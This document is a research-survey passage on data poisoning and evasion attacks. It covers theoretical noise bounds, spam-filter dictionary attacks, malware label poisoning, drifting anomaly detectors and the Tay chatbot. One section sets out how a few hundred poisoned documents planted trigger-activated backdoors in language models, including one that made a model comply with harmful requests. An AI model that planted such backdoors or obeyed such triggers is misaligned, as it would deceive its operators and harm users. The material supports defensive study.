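Their proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. A spam version has four messages, A, B, C and D, and two possible rules. Under both rules, C is spam and D is legitimate. Under the first rule, A is also spam and B is legitimate, while under the second, B is spam and A is legitimate. Whichever of A and B is spam makes up 10% of spam, and C makes up the rest. The other makes up 10% of legitimate mail, and D makes up the rest. A filter that misjudges A or B therefore has an error rate of at least 10% on one kind of mail, which is too high.

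If the first rule is true, the attacker submits B labelled as spam and A labelled as legitimate; if the second is true, it does the reverse. Among the examples labelled spam, the correctly labelled ambiguous message has a share of (1 − β) × 0.1 and the mislabelled one has a share of β. These shares are equal when β is about 9.1%. Under either rule, the examples labelled spam are then 9.1% A, 9.1% B and 81.8% C, and the examples labelled legitimate also match, so the learner can only guess which rule is true. An attacker with a larger share can reach the same result by submitting honest examples some of the time.

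More data doesn't help, because the two situations produce identical data however much is collected. Just below the threshold, learning may be possible, but it takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number needed is at least on the order of ε/Δ² plus a term for the complexity of the rules, where Δ is the distance between β and the threshold. Reducing that distance from 1 percentage point to 0.1 multiplies the first term by 100.

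Kearns and Li showed that, for the finite sets of rules they studied, a learner can succeed if β is below ε/4, or 2.5% in this example. The learner needs a large enough sample and must find a rule that nearly minimises disagreements with the data. Finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

The bound depends on how freely the attacker can choose the bad examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts adversarial errors with benign ones, such as labels that flip at random. For some kinds of rule, efficient algorithms can tolerate any rate of random flips below 50%. A learner might therefore tolerate a 40% rate of random flips but fail at a 9% rate of errors chosen by an attacker.

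Vassilev and colleagues list Kearns and Li's paper among the earliest instances of evasion. This looks like a mistake, since the paper is about corrupted training examples. Barreno and colleagues place the paper in the causative game.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others seems at first to contradict the 9% figure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models by adding a few hundred documents to their training data. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger, a particular string of text, and behave normally otherwise.

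Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the larger models more clean text, as developers normally do. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. They trained 72 models in total, three for each configuration.

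They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. These 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model's share is more than 50,000 times smaller than Kearns and Li's 9.1%.

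Both results are right, because they answer different questions. Kearns and Li asked when an attacker can stop every possible learning algorithm from reaching a given accuracy on ordinary inputs. They measured errors on the distribution that supplies the clean training examples, and remarked that a learner may in effect ignore examples that are extremely rare in it. Inputs with a secret trigger almost never occur in that distribution, so a backdoored model could get all of them wrong and still count as a success by their definition. Souly and colleagues asked whether an attacker could control a model's behaviour on inputs with the trigger without changing its behaviour on other inputs, and they tested this with ordinary training methods rather than every possible algorithm.

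This probably also explains why one result is a percentage and the other a number of documents. In the Kearns–Li proof, false examples compete with true examples of the same message, so the attacker has to match their frequency. Clean training text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it provides almost no examples that contradict the poisoned documents. SpamBayes has the same property on a small scale. If a made-up word appears only in spam, its raw score is 1 however much legitimate mail the training set contains. The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a default, so the attacker may need several messages, but that number doesn't grow with the rest of the data.

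The analogy is limited because further training can weaken what a neural network has learned. In a second set of experiments by Souly and colleagues, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether backdoors planted this early would survive the later training that developers use to make models safe and helpful. In separate experiments, they poisoned that later stage directly, teaching a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

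In its own summary, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. A more complicated behaviour may take more than 250 examples, so that number should not be treated as a constant for language models in general. There is much stronger evidence against judging this kind of attack by its share of the training data.

### Backdoors need both kinds of access

Backdoors use both attacker procedures in the causative game. A_T puts the trigger into the training data, and A_E later adds it to an input. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The attack on Polygraph seems to be a counterexample, because the attackers planted a feature in the worms used for training and then left it out of later ones.

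At deployment, the second half of a backdoor attack looks just like evasion, because the parameters stay fixed, somebody alters an input, and the model gives the wrong answer. Yet Vassilev and colleagues discuss backdoors in their chapter on poisoning, and Souly and colleagues call them a subclass of data poisoning. Most authors also classify backdoors as poisoning.

A backdoor trigger would normally do nothing to a clean model. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that Vassilev and colleagues identify as the first backdoor poisoning attack, the researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attacker therefore creates the weakness during training, whereas in ordinary evasion the model already has it.

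The optimisation problems lead to the same conclusion. In a backdoor attack, the examples in the outer problem carry the trigger, and the attacker wants the model to give a chosen wrong answer on them. The attacker usually also wants the model to do well on ordinary inputs, so that nobody notices the attack. Both goals depend on w*, so this is a two-level problem. Once the model is in use, the attacker has no search left to do and only has to add the trigger, a pattern chosen in advance.

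Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for backdoors in facial recognition systems. Someone who happened to wear the right sunglasses could presumably set off such a backdoor without knowing it existed. Removing the backdoor would still require finding the poisoned data or repairing the model, and most of the defences that Vassilev and colleagues list do one or the other.

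### When adversarial examples become poison

Fowl and colleagues avoided the two-level problem by solving the evasion problem instead. They trained a model on clean images and fixed its parameters. They then used gradient ascent to alter every image in the training set so that this model would misclassify it, changing no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They kept the original labels on these adversarial examples and trained new models on them.

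On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, a standard network trained on clean data classified 94.56% of new images correctly. The same type of network trained on the altered data classified 6.25% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size reduced accuracy only to 90.52%. The attack also worked on network designs other than the one used to make the alterations.

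The altered images evidently contained useful information with the wrong labels attached. If the first model mistakes an altered dog for a cat, the image contains faint patterns that networks associate with cats. A new network that trains on this image under the label "dog" learns to associate those patterns with dogs and later classifies real cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues checked this by relabelling the altered images with the first model's predictions. A network trained on these apparently wrong labels reached 75.69% accuracy.

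The headline result requires altering the entire training set, which is a serious limitation for an attack. When half the images were clean, accuracy was 92.20%, compared with 92.48% for a network trained on the clean half alone, so the altered images were useless for training but did little harm. Someone who controls a small part of a dataset would gain little, but the method suits the use Fowl and colleagues had in mind, in which a social media company alters the photos it publishes so that others can't train on them.

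The experiment matters for classification because the same image file can be used for evasion or poisoning, and inspecting its pixels would not reveal which. It is an evasion attack when shown to the first model, whose parameters are fixed, and a poisoning attack when placed in a training set under its original label. Adversarial examples can also be used as a defence. In adversarial training, the defender keeps generating new ones against the current model and trains on them with their correct labels, which makes the model harder to fool. When Fowl and colleagues applied this to their own poisoned data, accuracy recovered to 83.01%.

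## When an altered input counts as poisoning: following it from deployment to the parameters

Fowl and colleagues first used their altered images to attack a fixed model, then had to place them in a training set themselves. With an updating model, a single input can serve both uses, because the model scores it on arrival and may train on it later. Whether the input counts as evasion, poisoning or both therefore depends on what happens after the model answers.

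### The update path

An input received during deployment can change a model's parameters only if the system stores it, selects it for training, labels it and runs an update whose result is deployed. These four steps are the update path. They can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to weeks, and labelling sometimes comes before selection.

A filter that scores a message and keeps nothing cannot learn from it. In online learning, storage may last only a moment, but with periodic retraining, the operator has to keep the message, or at least its features, until the next retraining run.

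Whether an altered input is selected for training depends on the operator's routine. Nelson and colleagues consider three organisations. The first retrains on all its mail, so anything an attacker sends gets into its training set. The second labels a training set by hand and will include attack emails as spam, because they are spam. The third retrains only on the filter's mistakes, so it leaves out any spam that the filter catches.

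The label determines which way the update moves the model's parameters. It can come from a person, a fixed rule or the model's own prediction, and an attacker may be able to influence any of these. The Gmail spammers who marked their own mail as "not spam" attacked this step directly, without needing to disguise any messages.

Even an input that reaches the update may have little effect. For example, if the weighted-sum filter already gave the label a probability near 1, the weights barely change. With periodic retraining, the run produces a candidate model, and if the operator tests and rejects it, the deployed parameters stay the same.

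If the process stops at any of these steps before the update, the input does not change the deployed model. If the input had already fooled the model, the attacker has carried out only an evasion attack. Deleting a message from the training store after the update does not reverse the change it made to the weights.

### Where the harm falls

This suggests a test for any altered input sent to a deployed model. The input is evasion if it causes harm on that same input through the model's present parameters, and poisoning if it changes the parameters in a way that causes harm on later inputs. An input that does both belongs in both categories.

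To state the test more exactly, let w be the parameters when the altered input x′ arrives and w₁ the parameters at some later time. Let w₀ be the parameters the system would have had at that later time if the attacker's inputs had never arrived and everything else had stayed the same. Then

- x′ evades the model if the alteration makes f(x′, w) wrong;
- x′ poisons the model if, for some later input z, f(z, w₁) is wrong and f(z, w₀) is right.

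The comparison with w₀ excludes the many updates that change the model without doing harm. It also excludes later errors that the model would have made anyway, so these don't count as poisoning.

Attackers usually send more than one message, so it makes sense to test all of an attacker's messages together. A single email among 10,000 may not change any later verdict, even if a hundred copies of it would change many. When training involves chance, as it does for neural networks, two runs on identical data can also disagree about a borderline input, so an investigator would have to compare several runs with the attacker's data and several without it.

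### A filter with two weights

Suppose a filter describes each message by two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), where x₁ measures sales language and x₂ measures ordinary business vocabulary. It flags a message as spam when its score, w·x, is above 0, with w = (2, −1). A spammer's message of (1, 0.9) scores 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, so the filter flags it. The spammer then pads the message with business words until it becomes (1, 2.1), which scores 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 and passes.

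If the filter is frozen, sending the padded message is evasion and doesn't change the filter. The filter will pass the padded message and flag the original every time the spammer sends either one.

Now suppose the filter learns online and treats each message it passes as benign. After each one it takes a logistic gradient step with a rate of 0.5:

w ← w − 0.5·p·x′, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x′))

The spammer sends the padded message three times.

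| Copies trained on | Weights | Score of padded message | Score of original message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.00, −1.00) | −0.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | (1.76, −1.50) | −1.38 | 0.41 |
| 2 | (1.66, −1.71) | −1.93 | 0.12 |
| 3 | (1.60, −1.84) | −2.27 | −0.06 |

After three copies, the original message passes unaltered. The filter has not received the original during this time, but the two messages share features, so each step lowers the original's score by 0.5·p times their dot product, which is 1×1 + 2.1×0.9 = 2.89. The same steps lower the score of anyone else's message that contains sales language or business words, so other spammers benefit too.

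All three copies evaded the filter, and together they poisoned it. The evasion made the poisoning possible, since the filter labels a message benign only because it passed. The steps get smaller because p falls from 0.48 to 0.20 and then 0.13 as the filter assigns the padded message a higher probability of being benign. These shrinking steps are one of several limits on what an attacker can do to a model that learns from a stream.

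If the recipient instead marks the first copy as spam and the filter trains on that label, the weights become (2.26, −0.45). The original's score rises to 1.86 and the padded version's to 1.32, so the filter now catches both. However, it also blocks an honest invoice at (0.3, 1), whose score rises from −0.4 to 0.23. The spammer's first message still evaded the filter, and it also harmed later mail, though not in a way that helps the spammer.

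### What the attacker meant to do

That spammer has caused poisoning by accident. Whether to call it an attack depends on whether "attack" describes the attacker's aim or the effect on the system, which often differ.

A 2006 Virus Bulletin article sorts attacks on spam filters by aim. Type I attacks attempt to get spam delivered, and type II attacks attempt to cause false positives by turning innocent words into signs of spam. Adding common words to spam can have either effect. In a 2004 experiment described in the article, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam messages they used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages it called spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. A spammer who adds common words to get messages delivered could do the same damage without thinking about training.

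These figures don't isolate the effect of poisoning, because the words appeared in both the training and the test messages. Precision can fall because the filter blocks more legitimate mail, or because padded spam gets past it and it makes fewer correct detections. Only legitimate mail blocked because the filter's parameters changed would count as poisoning under the test.

An attacker can also attempt poisoning and fail, for example if the operator discards the "watch" emails before retraining. An incident report is clearest when it classifies the effect by following the input through the update path and records the aim separately, if known. The aim helps predict what the attacker will do next. A spammer who only wants emails delivered will probably abandon a disguise that stops working, whereas someone who wants to change the filter may keep sending messages that it catches.

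### Spam filters that retrain

In the "watch" scenario, which Barreno and colleagues call "the spam foretold", innocent mail trains a filter to accept a later advertisement. The filter is right to pass the innocent mail, so that stage involves no evasion. The later campaign involves none either, because the training has changed the filter's parameters and the advertisement gets through without a disguise. The attack is therefore only poisoning, even though it ends with spam in an inbox, the usual goal of evasion.

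The main difficulty is timing, because the innocent mail has no effect if the campaign begins before the filter retrains. Barreno and colleagues add that it may be harder to teach the filter to accept words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra". The task is easier for a spammer with many variants of an advertisement, because only one of them has to get past the filter.

The attacks on SpamBayes also harm only later mail, but the mail they harm is legitimate. Nelson and colleagues reasoned that adding a word to an attack email raises that word's spam score without changing the score of any other word, and that raising a word's score never makes a message look less like spam. The best attack email therefore contains every possible word. Nobody can send such an email, so the researchers simulated it and then tested two practical substitutes, a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words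 and a list of words from Usenet. They call these dictionary attacks.

The messages came from a public collection of 92,189 emails based on the Enron corpus. For the main experiment, the researchers divided 10,000 of them, half spam, into ten parts. They repeatedly trained the filter on nine parts and tested it on the remaining one, with and without attack emails in the training set. The attack emails had empty headers. This design follows the test closely because it compares a poisoned filter with a control filter on mail the attacker had not tampered with.

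With 101 attack emails, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. It did considerably more damage than the dictionary, although the two lists share around 61,000 words. Nelson and colleagues attribute the difference to the slang and common misspellings in the Usenet list. The simulated email containing every word quickly led the filter to classify all legitimate mail as spam.

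Under the SpamBayes formula, rare words are the easiest to poison. In a training set with 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that appears in two legitimate messages and no spam has a raw score of 0, which rises to 0.98 after 101 attack emails containing the word. The same attack raises the score of a common word, found in 1,000 legitimate messages and 200 spam messages, only from 0.17 to 0.23. Huang and colleagues note that rare words are also less likely to appear in future mail. An attacker can compensate by using a huge list of words, because most legitimate emails contain at least some uncommon ones.

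The focused attack targets one expected email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker guesses some of its words, perhaps the names of the competitor's products and employees, and sends spam containing them. Nelson and colleagues used a 5,000-message inbox and 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets, and gave each attack email the header of a real spam message. They varied the chance of guessing each word from 10% to 90%. In one test, 300 attack emails, equal to 6% of the inbox (the paper reports 16%), changed the filter's verdict on 60% of targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

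Partial guesses work because the attack raises the spam scores of the words in its emails much more than it lowers the scores of other words. The other scores fall slightly because the attack adds spam messages that don't contain those words. Barreno and colleagues (2010) averaged the focused attack's effect over 200 targets and found it comparable to that of the Usenet attack.

Neither attack needs to evade the filter if the operator trains it on all mail. Even when the filter correctly classifies every attack email as spam, training on those emails can still make it less accurate. If the operator trains only on the filter's mistakes, the same emails must first get past the filter to eventually cause the same harm.

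### Malware feeds and industrial detectors

In a spam filter, the model that receives an input is usually the one that learns from it. In malware detection, the path from an input to a model update can run through several organisations. VirusTotal, for example, scans submitted files with dozens of commercial antivirus engines and stores the files with the results. Researchers and security companies often take training data from it and count a file as malicious if enough engines flag it.

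Vassilev and colleagues cite a poisoning incident in which someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the samples all had the same compile time, and someone had used a tool called metame to rewrite the original file into mutant variants. Some variants would not run but still received the ransomware family's label.

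Vassilev and colleagues list this among real-world poisoning attacks, but AVID's details are not enough to meet the test. A ransomware label on a broken file is an error about that file itself, and the presence of such files in a shared collection shows that they were stored and labelled. To establish poisoning, an investigator would also need to find a detector that trained on the mutants and then misjudged other files because of them. That may well have happened, since companies train on these feeds.

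Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Trust under siege*, tested both halves of such an attack in separate experiments. They took harmless Android apps and inserted a tiny file that antivirus engines recognise as malware into a resource folder, where it did not change what the app did. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, where an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each one. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 control apps, which they had unpacked and repacked without the file.

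The machine-learning detectors in the study do not use the folder that held the file, so each altered app looks just like a harmless one to them but arrives with a malicious label. The researchers simulated this second half of the attack offline to avoid contaminating VirusTotal further. They put 328 mislabelled apps, about 1% of the data, into a training set of some 32,000. With false alarms held at 0.1%, a neural network's detection rate fell by about 10%. It took 3,287 mislabelled apps to cause a similar drop in a model built from boosted decision trees.

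They also targeted individual apps by cloning a chosen app, adjusting the clones' code so that they would surround the original in the detector's feature space, and labeling them malicious. In some configurations, five clones were enough to make the detector flag the unaltered original.

Each spoofed file deceives one system and poisons another. The antivirus engines, using their existing rules, wrongly flag a harmless app as malicious, which resembles evasion in reverse. (One could argue that the engines are right, because the app does contain a known malicious file.) Lan and colleagues stress that their attack doesn't require the antivirus companies to retrain anything. The poisoning harms a separate detector that is trained on the engines' labels and whose developers may never have dealt with the attacker. A threat model for the detector therefore has to cover anyone who can influence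 those engines, as well as anyone who can send it files.

Vassilev and colleagues explain that operators of industrial control systems often retrain attack detectors on data collected while the plant is running, because the signals drift gradually. During collection, an attacker can imitate the signals that corrupted sensors would produce. The detector learns to accept these signals and later misses a real attack that produces them.

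If the imitation signals do no damage to the plant until the detector has retrained, the attack is poisoning alone, as in the spam example. Whether it also requires evasion depends on how the operator selects training data. If the operator trains on everything, the false signals will be included even if they raise an alarm. If the operator leaves out periods with alarms, the false signals must get past the current detector to be included.

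In detectors of this sort, the labelling may be only an assumption that the training data is normal. The backbone network detector that Huang and colleagues attacked is trained without labels, on the assumption that its traffic contains nothing malicious. An industrial detector that learns normal behaviour in the same way would treat whatever the operator feeds it as normal. Freezing the detector would prevent new inputs from changing its parameters, but its model of normal behaviour would become outdated as the plant drifted.

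### Did Tay learn from its users?

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users got it to post racist and sexist messages. Vassilev and colleagues call it the first real-world poisoning attack and state that user interactions updated Tay in real time. The public record is less clear about whether Tay was updated this way, but if it was, it would be an obvious case of online learning going wrong.

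Microsoft presented Tay as a bot that would learn. Vanian's *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016) reported that Tay was meant to learn more about language from the data it collected as more people chatted with it. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016) quotes a line promising that Tay would get smarter with more chat, to make the experience more personalised. But a bot can personalise its replies by storing facts about a user, without any change to its parameters.

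The same article describes a much simpler way to make Tay say something offensive. Users tweeted "repeat after me" at the bot, and it repeated the message that followed. A frozen program can do this by following its existing rules, and the harm occurs in that same exchange, so these tweets are not evidence of poisoning. They are closer to evasion, because users found an input that got past Microsoft's safeguards, though it is a stretch to say they fooled a model by asking it to repeat a sentence.

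Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), does not settle whether users' messages changed Tay's parameters. It blames a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but does not identify the vulnerability. It mentions that Microsoft expected the AI to improve through more interaction, but not that anyone retrained the model on users' messages or that the model updated itself during its day online. A company spokesperson told the trade publication eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which also need not involve learning.

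Later catalogues of attacks are more definite. The Adversarial Threat Matrix says that Tay used its conversations with Twitter users as training data and cites Microsoft's apology, although that claim isn't in the apology. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces an account from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, says that users skewed Tay's dataset with the "repeat after me" function, and that Tay then repeated the offensive language to innocent users without being prompted.

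Unprompted repetition would be much better evidence, because the harm would reach people who had not taken part in the attack. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* provides some contemporary support for it, reporting that the account began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive conversations of its own. But a bot could also produce such posts by retrieving stored messages or using material it had learned before release. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know what Microsoft stored, what it selected and whether any parameters changed that day.

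Users most likely abused Tay's repeat function, and they may also have poisoned the model. The case remains a good warning about releasing a chatbot that learns from the public, but it is weak evidence of how quickly users can change a model's parameters.

### If every update is training, are the old definitions enough?

One can object that the existing definitions already cover this case. A message is a test input when the filter scores it and a training example when the filter learns from it, so it can be evasion in the first role and poisoning in the second. Barreno and colleagues allowed for this in 2010, when they wrote that a classifier may alternate between training and evaluation, and may retrain on some or all of its accumulated data.

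Much of this is right. Models that keep learning don't create a third type of attack beyond evasion and poisoning, and the test uses the ordinary meanings of both words. If every update is training, then users can poison a deployed model.

What it leaves out is the connection between the two roles when one input has to succeed in both. Huang and colleagues allow a causative attacker to coordinate the corruption of training data with the corruption of evaluation data, but their game has a separate procedure for each dataset. The spammer with the two-weight filter has only one message to choose. That choice can be written as a single problem:

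max over x′ of ℓ(y, x′, w) + λ Σⱼ ℓ(yⱼ, xⱼ, w⁺(x′))

Here w⁺(x′) denotes the parameters after the filter has trained on x′, and λ is how much the attacker cares about later messages compared with this one. The first term is the evasion problem and the second is the poisoning problem, with the same x′ in both. This input affects w⁺ through both its features and its label, because the filter labels it benign only if it passes.

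The two aims can conflict. If the spammer pads the message further, to (1, 3), it scores −1 instead of −0.1 and evades the filter by a wider margin. But the filter learns less from this message because it already classifies it as benign with more confidence. After training on three copies, the filter still flags the original message, with a score of 0.33, whereas three copies of the lightly padded message were enough to get the original through. A researcher who measured only evasion would rate the heavier padding as the stronger attack, while one who measured only poisoning would prefer the lighter padding and miss how close that message came to being flagged.

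An updating model also lets the attacker learn between steps. The spammer can send one copy, check whether the original now gets through, and decide whether to send another. In the one-round game, the attacker must choose the poisoned data before the classifier exists.

The objection also leaves out delay. Suppose the two-weight filter stores the messages it passes during the week and updates its weights on Sunday, processing the three padded copies one after another. Until then it behaves exactly like a frozen filter. On Saturday the three messages count only as successful evasions, and by Monday they count as both evasion and poisoning. The old definitions classify the messages correctly on each day, but they have no term for a message that has evaded the filter and will poison it at the next update.

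The most useful time for the operator to find the three stored copies is before the filter trains on them. Deleting them on Saturday keeps the weights at (2, −1). By Monday, the operator has to restore the old weights or retrain without the copies, and in the meantime the filter will have let through whatever it learned to accept.

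## How far an attacker can move a model that learns from a stream

Three copies of a padded message were enough to change what the two-weight filter let through, but that filter adjusted its weights in very large steps. An operator needs to know how many inputs a realistic attack would take, and whether some changes are impossible however long the attack lasts. The clearest answers come from studying a very simple detector.

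### A detector that learns an average

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that represents each input, such as a web request, as a point in space. It keeps the mean c of the points it remembers, and accepts a new point x if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r

The detector accepts points inside a ball of radius r around the mean and raises an alarm for any point outside it. Engineers have used detectors like this to look for network intrusions and odd vibrations in jet engines.

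The detector moves its mean slightly towards each point it accepts and discards the points it rejects, so the test that raises alarms also selects the data the model learns from. The radius doesn't change. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and Kloft and Laskov point out that a learned radius would give attackers something else to poison.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful input A that currently lies outside the ball. The attacker knows the algorithm and the current mean, and can send new points but cannot edit old ones. Assuming the attacker knows the mean is fairly realistic, because anyone who can watch the traffic to the same application can calculate roughly the same mean.

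To find the best attack, write the attacker's point as x = c + b, where b is its offset from the centre. If the detector gives a new point a weight of 1/m, the centre moves by b/m. Only the part of b that points towards A helps the attacker, and b cannot be longer than r, or the detector will discard the point. The best choice is therefore

x = c + r·a

where a is the direction from the centre to A, written as a vector of length 1. The attacker sends a point at the very edge of the ball, on the side facing A, and the centre moves by r/m. The edge moves with it, so the next point can go slightly further out.

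The points sent along the way can be harmless in themselves. In that case they poison the detector without evading it, and A eventually gets through undisguised, like the advertisement that followed the innocent "watch" emails.

### Forgetting makes the detector cheaper to move

The number of points this takes depends on m, and therefore on what the detector does with old data. Suppose r = 1, the detector starts with n = 100 remembered points, and A is 4 away from the centre. The centre has to move by 3 before A is inside the ball.

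The first case is a detector with a fixed-size memory that follows what Kloft and Laskov call the average-out rule. Each new point replaces one point's worth of the current mean, so its weight is always 1/100. The attacker sends points at distances of 1, 1.01, 1.02 and so on from the original centre, and each one moves the centre by 0.01. After 300 points the centre has moved by 3, and the detector accepts A. In general, i attack points move the centre by i/n radii.

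A detector that never forgets gives the first attack point a weight of 1/101, the next 1/102, and so on. The total shift in radii, D, is the sum of these weights, which cannot exceed a logarithm:

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), so i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

For a shift of 3, the attacker needs about 100 × (e³ − 1), or 1,909 points.

| Shift of the centre, in radii | Points needed with a fixed memory of 100 | Points needed if the detector never forgets |
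|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 172 |
| 2 | 200 | about 639 |
| 3 | 300 | about 1,909 |

Nelson and Joseph had already found in 2006 that the effort needed to move a detector that never forgets grows exponentially with the distance. The result was surprisingly optimistic, but such a detector can't keep up with legitimate changes either. After a million ordinary requests, a new one moves the mean only a millionth of the way towards it, whoever sent it. If the company then redesigns its website, the detector may raise false alarms for a very long time. Kloft and Laskov conclude that remembering everything defeats the main purpose of learning online, and that a detector with a fixed memory "cannot be considered secure" if the attacker controls all of its input.

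They suggest a large memory as a compromise. With 1,000 remembered points, the attack in the example takes 3,000 points instead of 300, but the detector needs about ten times as many requests to follow a genuine change. The mean doesn't show who sent each point, so whatever slows the attacker's effect on it slows the effect of honest users equally.

A more careful rule for choosing which point to forget doesn't seem to help. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average as average-out. Dropping the oldest point is at least as bad, because the oldest points lie behind the moving centre, so removing them pushes it further along. Kloft and Laskov had more hope for dropping the remembered point nearest to the new one, since this should preserve variety. But in their simulation, with 100 remembered points and 500 attack points, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of points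 sent. The centre moved faster when the data had more dimensions, and with many dimensions this rule was worse than average-out.

### Honest traffic pulls the model back

These counts assume that nobody else uses the system during the attack. In a 2010 preprint of the same paper, Kloft and Laskov assume instead that the attacker supplies only a share ν of the points and honest users supply the rest, which gives a much better result for the defender.

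Suppose the centre has already moved by D radii. An attack point pushes it a further 1/n. An honest point comes, on average, from the original centre, so it pulls the mean back by D/n. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, and so the expected shift can never exceed

D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.053 radii, and an attacker with half of it by at most one radius. The shift of 3 in the example would take more than 75% of the traffic. The size of the memory affects how quickly the centre approaches its limit, but not how far it can eventually move.

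This calculation assumes, rather unrealistically, that the detector goes on accepting all honest points after the centre has moved. Some of them will fall outside the ball, and the detector will discard them. They then stop pulling the centre back, and the attacker's share of the accepted points rises. After a shift of 3 radii, the new ball doesn't overlap the old one, so the detector would reject all honest traffic, which an operator would surely notice.

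Kloft and Laskov therefore added a limit on false alarms. If the detector starts to reject more than a share α of honest points, it returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. With this rule in place, the expected shift is at most

(ν/(1 − ν) + α) / (1 − α)

For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, that comes to 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. But to measure false alarms reliably, the operator needs a supply of requests known to be honest.

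They tested this on 2,950 real web requests and on attacks from 20 classes, which they generated with Metasploit, a security testing tool. These attacks were much closer to normal traffic than A is in the example. The centre had to move between 0.058 and 0.179 radii, depending on the attack. When the attacker controlled all the traffic and the detector remembered 250 requests, the attacker never had to replace more than about 35% of them, even though the difficulty of turning an ideal point in space into a valid web request roughly halved the attack's speed.

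When honest users also sent requests, the formula implied that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of the hardest case, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, so the formula was about right. Kloft and Laskov argue that on a busy website this much traffic could be too expensive for a criminal who wants to make money. On a site with a few hundred visits a day, though, it might mean only a few dozen requests, so the protection depends more on how busy the site is than on the detector.

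### The Boiling Frog attack

An attacker can move a model in small steps even if it doesn't learn continuously. Huang and colleagues describe attacks on the backbone network detector, which uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which traffic varies most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from them.

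The attacker plans to flood one route through the network in a denial-of-service attack, and first adds irregular bursts of junk traffic, called chaff, to that route. The chaff makes the route's traffic vary more, so at the next training run the normal directions rotate towards that route. The later flood then looks like variation the detector has learned to expect.

In the single-period version of the attack, the chaff affects one week of training data. An attacker who could see the traffic at one entry point raised the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28% by adding 10% more traffic. Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew nothing about the traffic and added chaff at random, and one who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know that much, but the last case helps establish how bad an attack of this type could get.

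The Boiling Frog attack lasts for several weeks. Each week the operator removes everything the current detector flags and trains a new detector on what is left. A large amount of chaff might be removed at this step, so the attacker starts with a little and multiplies the amount by a constant factor every week. Each new detector has learned from the previous week's chaff, so it lets slightly more through.

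Huang and colleagues tried weekly growth factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15. With the two largest, the detector missed many more attacks within a few weeks. The two smallest took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier summary of the project, reported a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks in which traffic volume grew by 5% a week.

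A slow schedule helps the attacker because more of the chaff gets past the operator's cleaning and into the training data. The results of 50% for "5%" and 28% for "10%" are not evidence that going slowly requires less chaff, because if the 5% weekly increases compound, traffic ends up about 16% higher.

The method resembles the attack on the centroid detector. In both cases, the current model filters the next model's training data, and the attacker keeps the poisoned data just within the filter's limits. This detector also quickly loses what it learned from older traffic, because each version trains only on the previous week's. The weekly schedule gives the operator time to inspect the data, but the attack is designed to pass inspection by last week's detector.

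### Attackers who know the whole stream

Classifiers trained by gradient descent are harder to analyse with geometry, so researchers have looked for attacks by optimisation. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, considered a linear classifier that updates its weights after each labelled example. The attacker may change up to K examples in a stream of T and has one of two goals:

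- semi-online: maximise f(w_T)
- fully online: maximise f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T)

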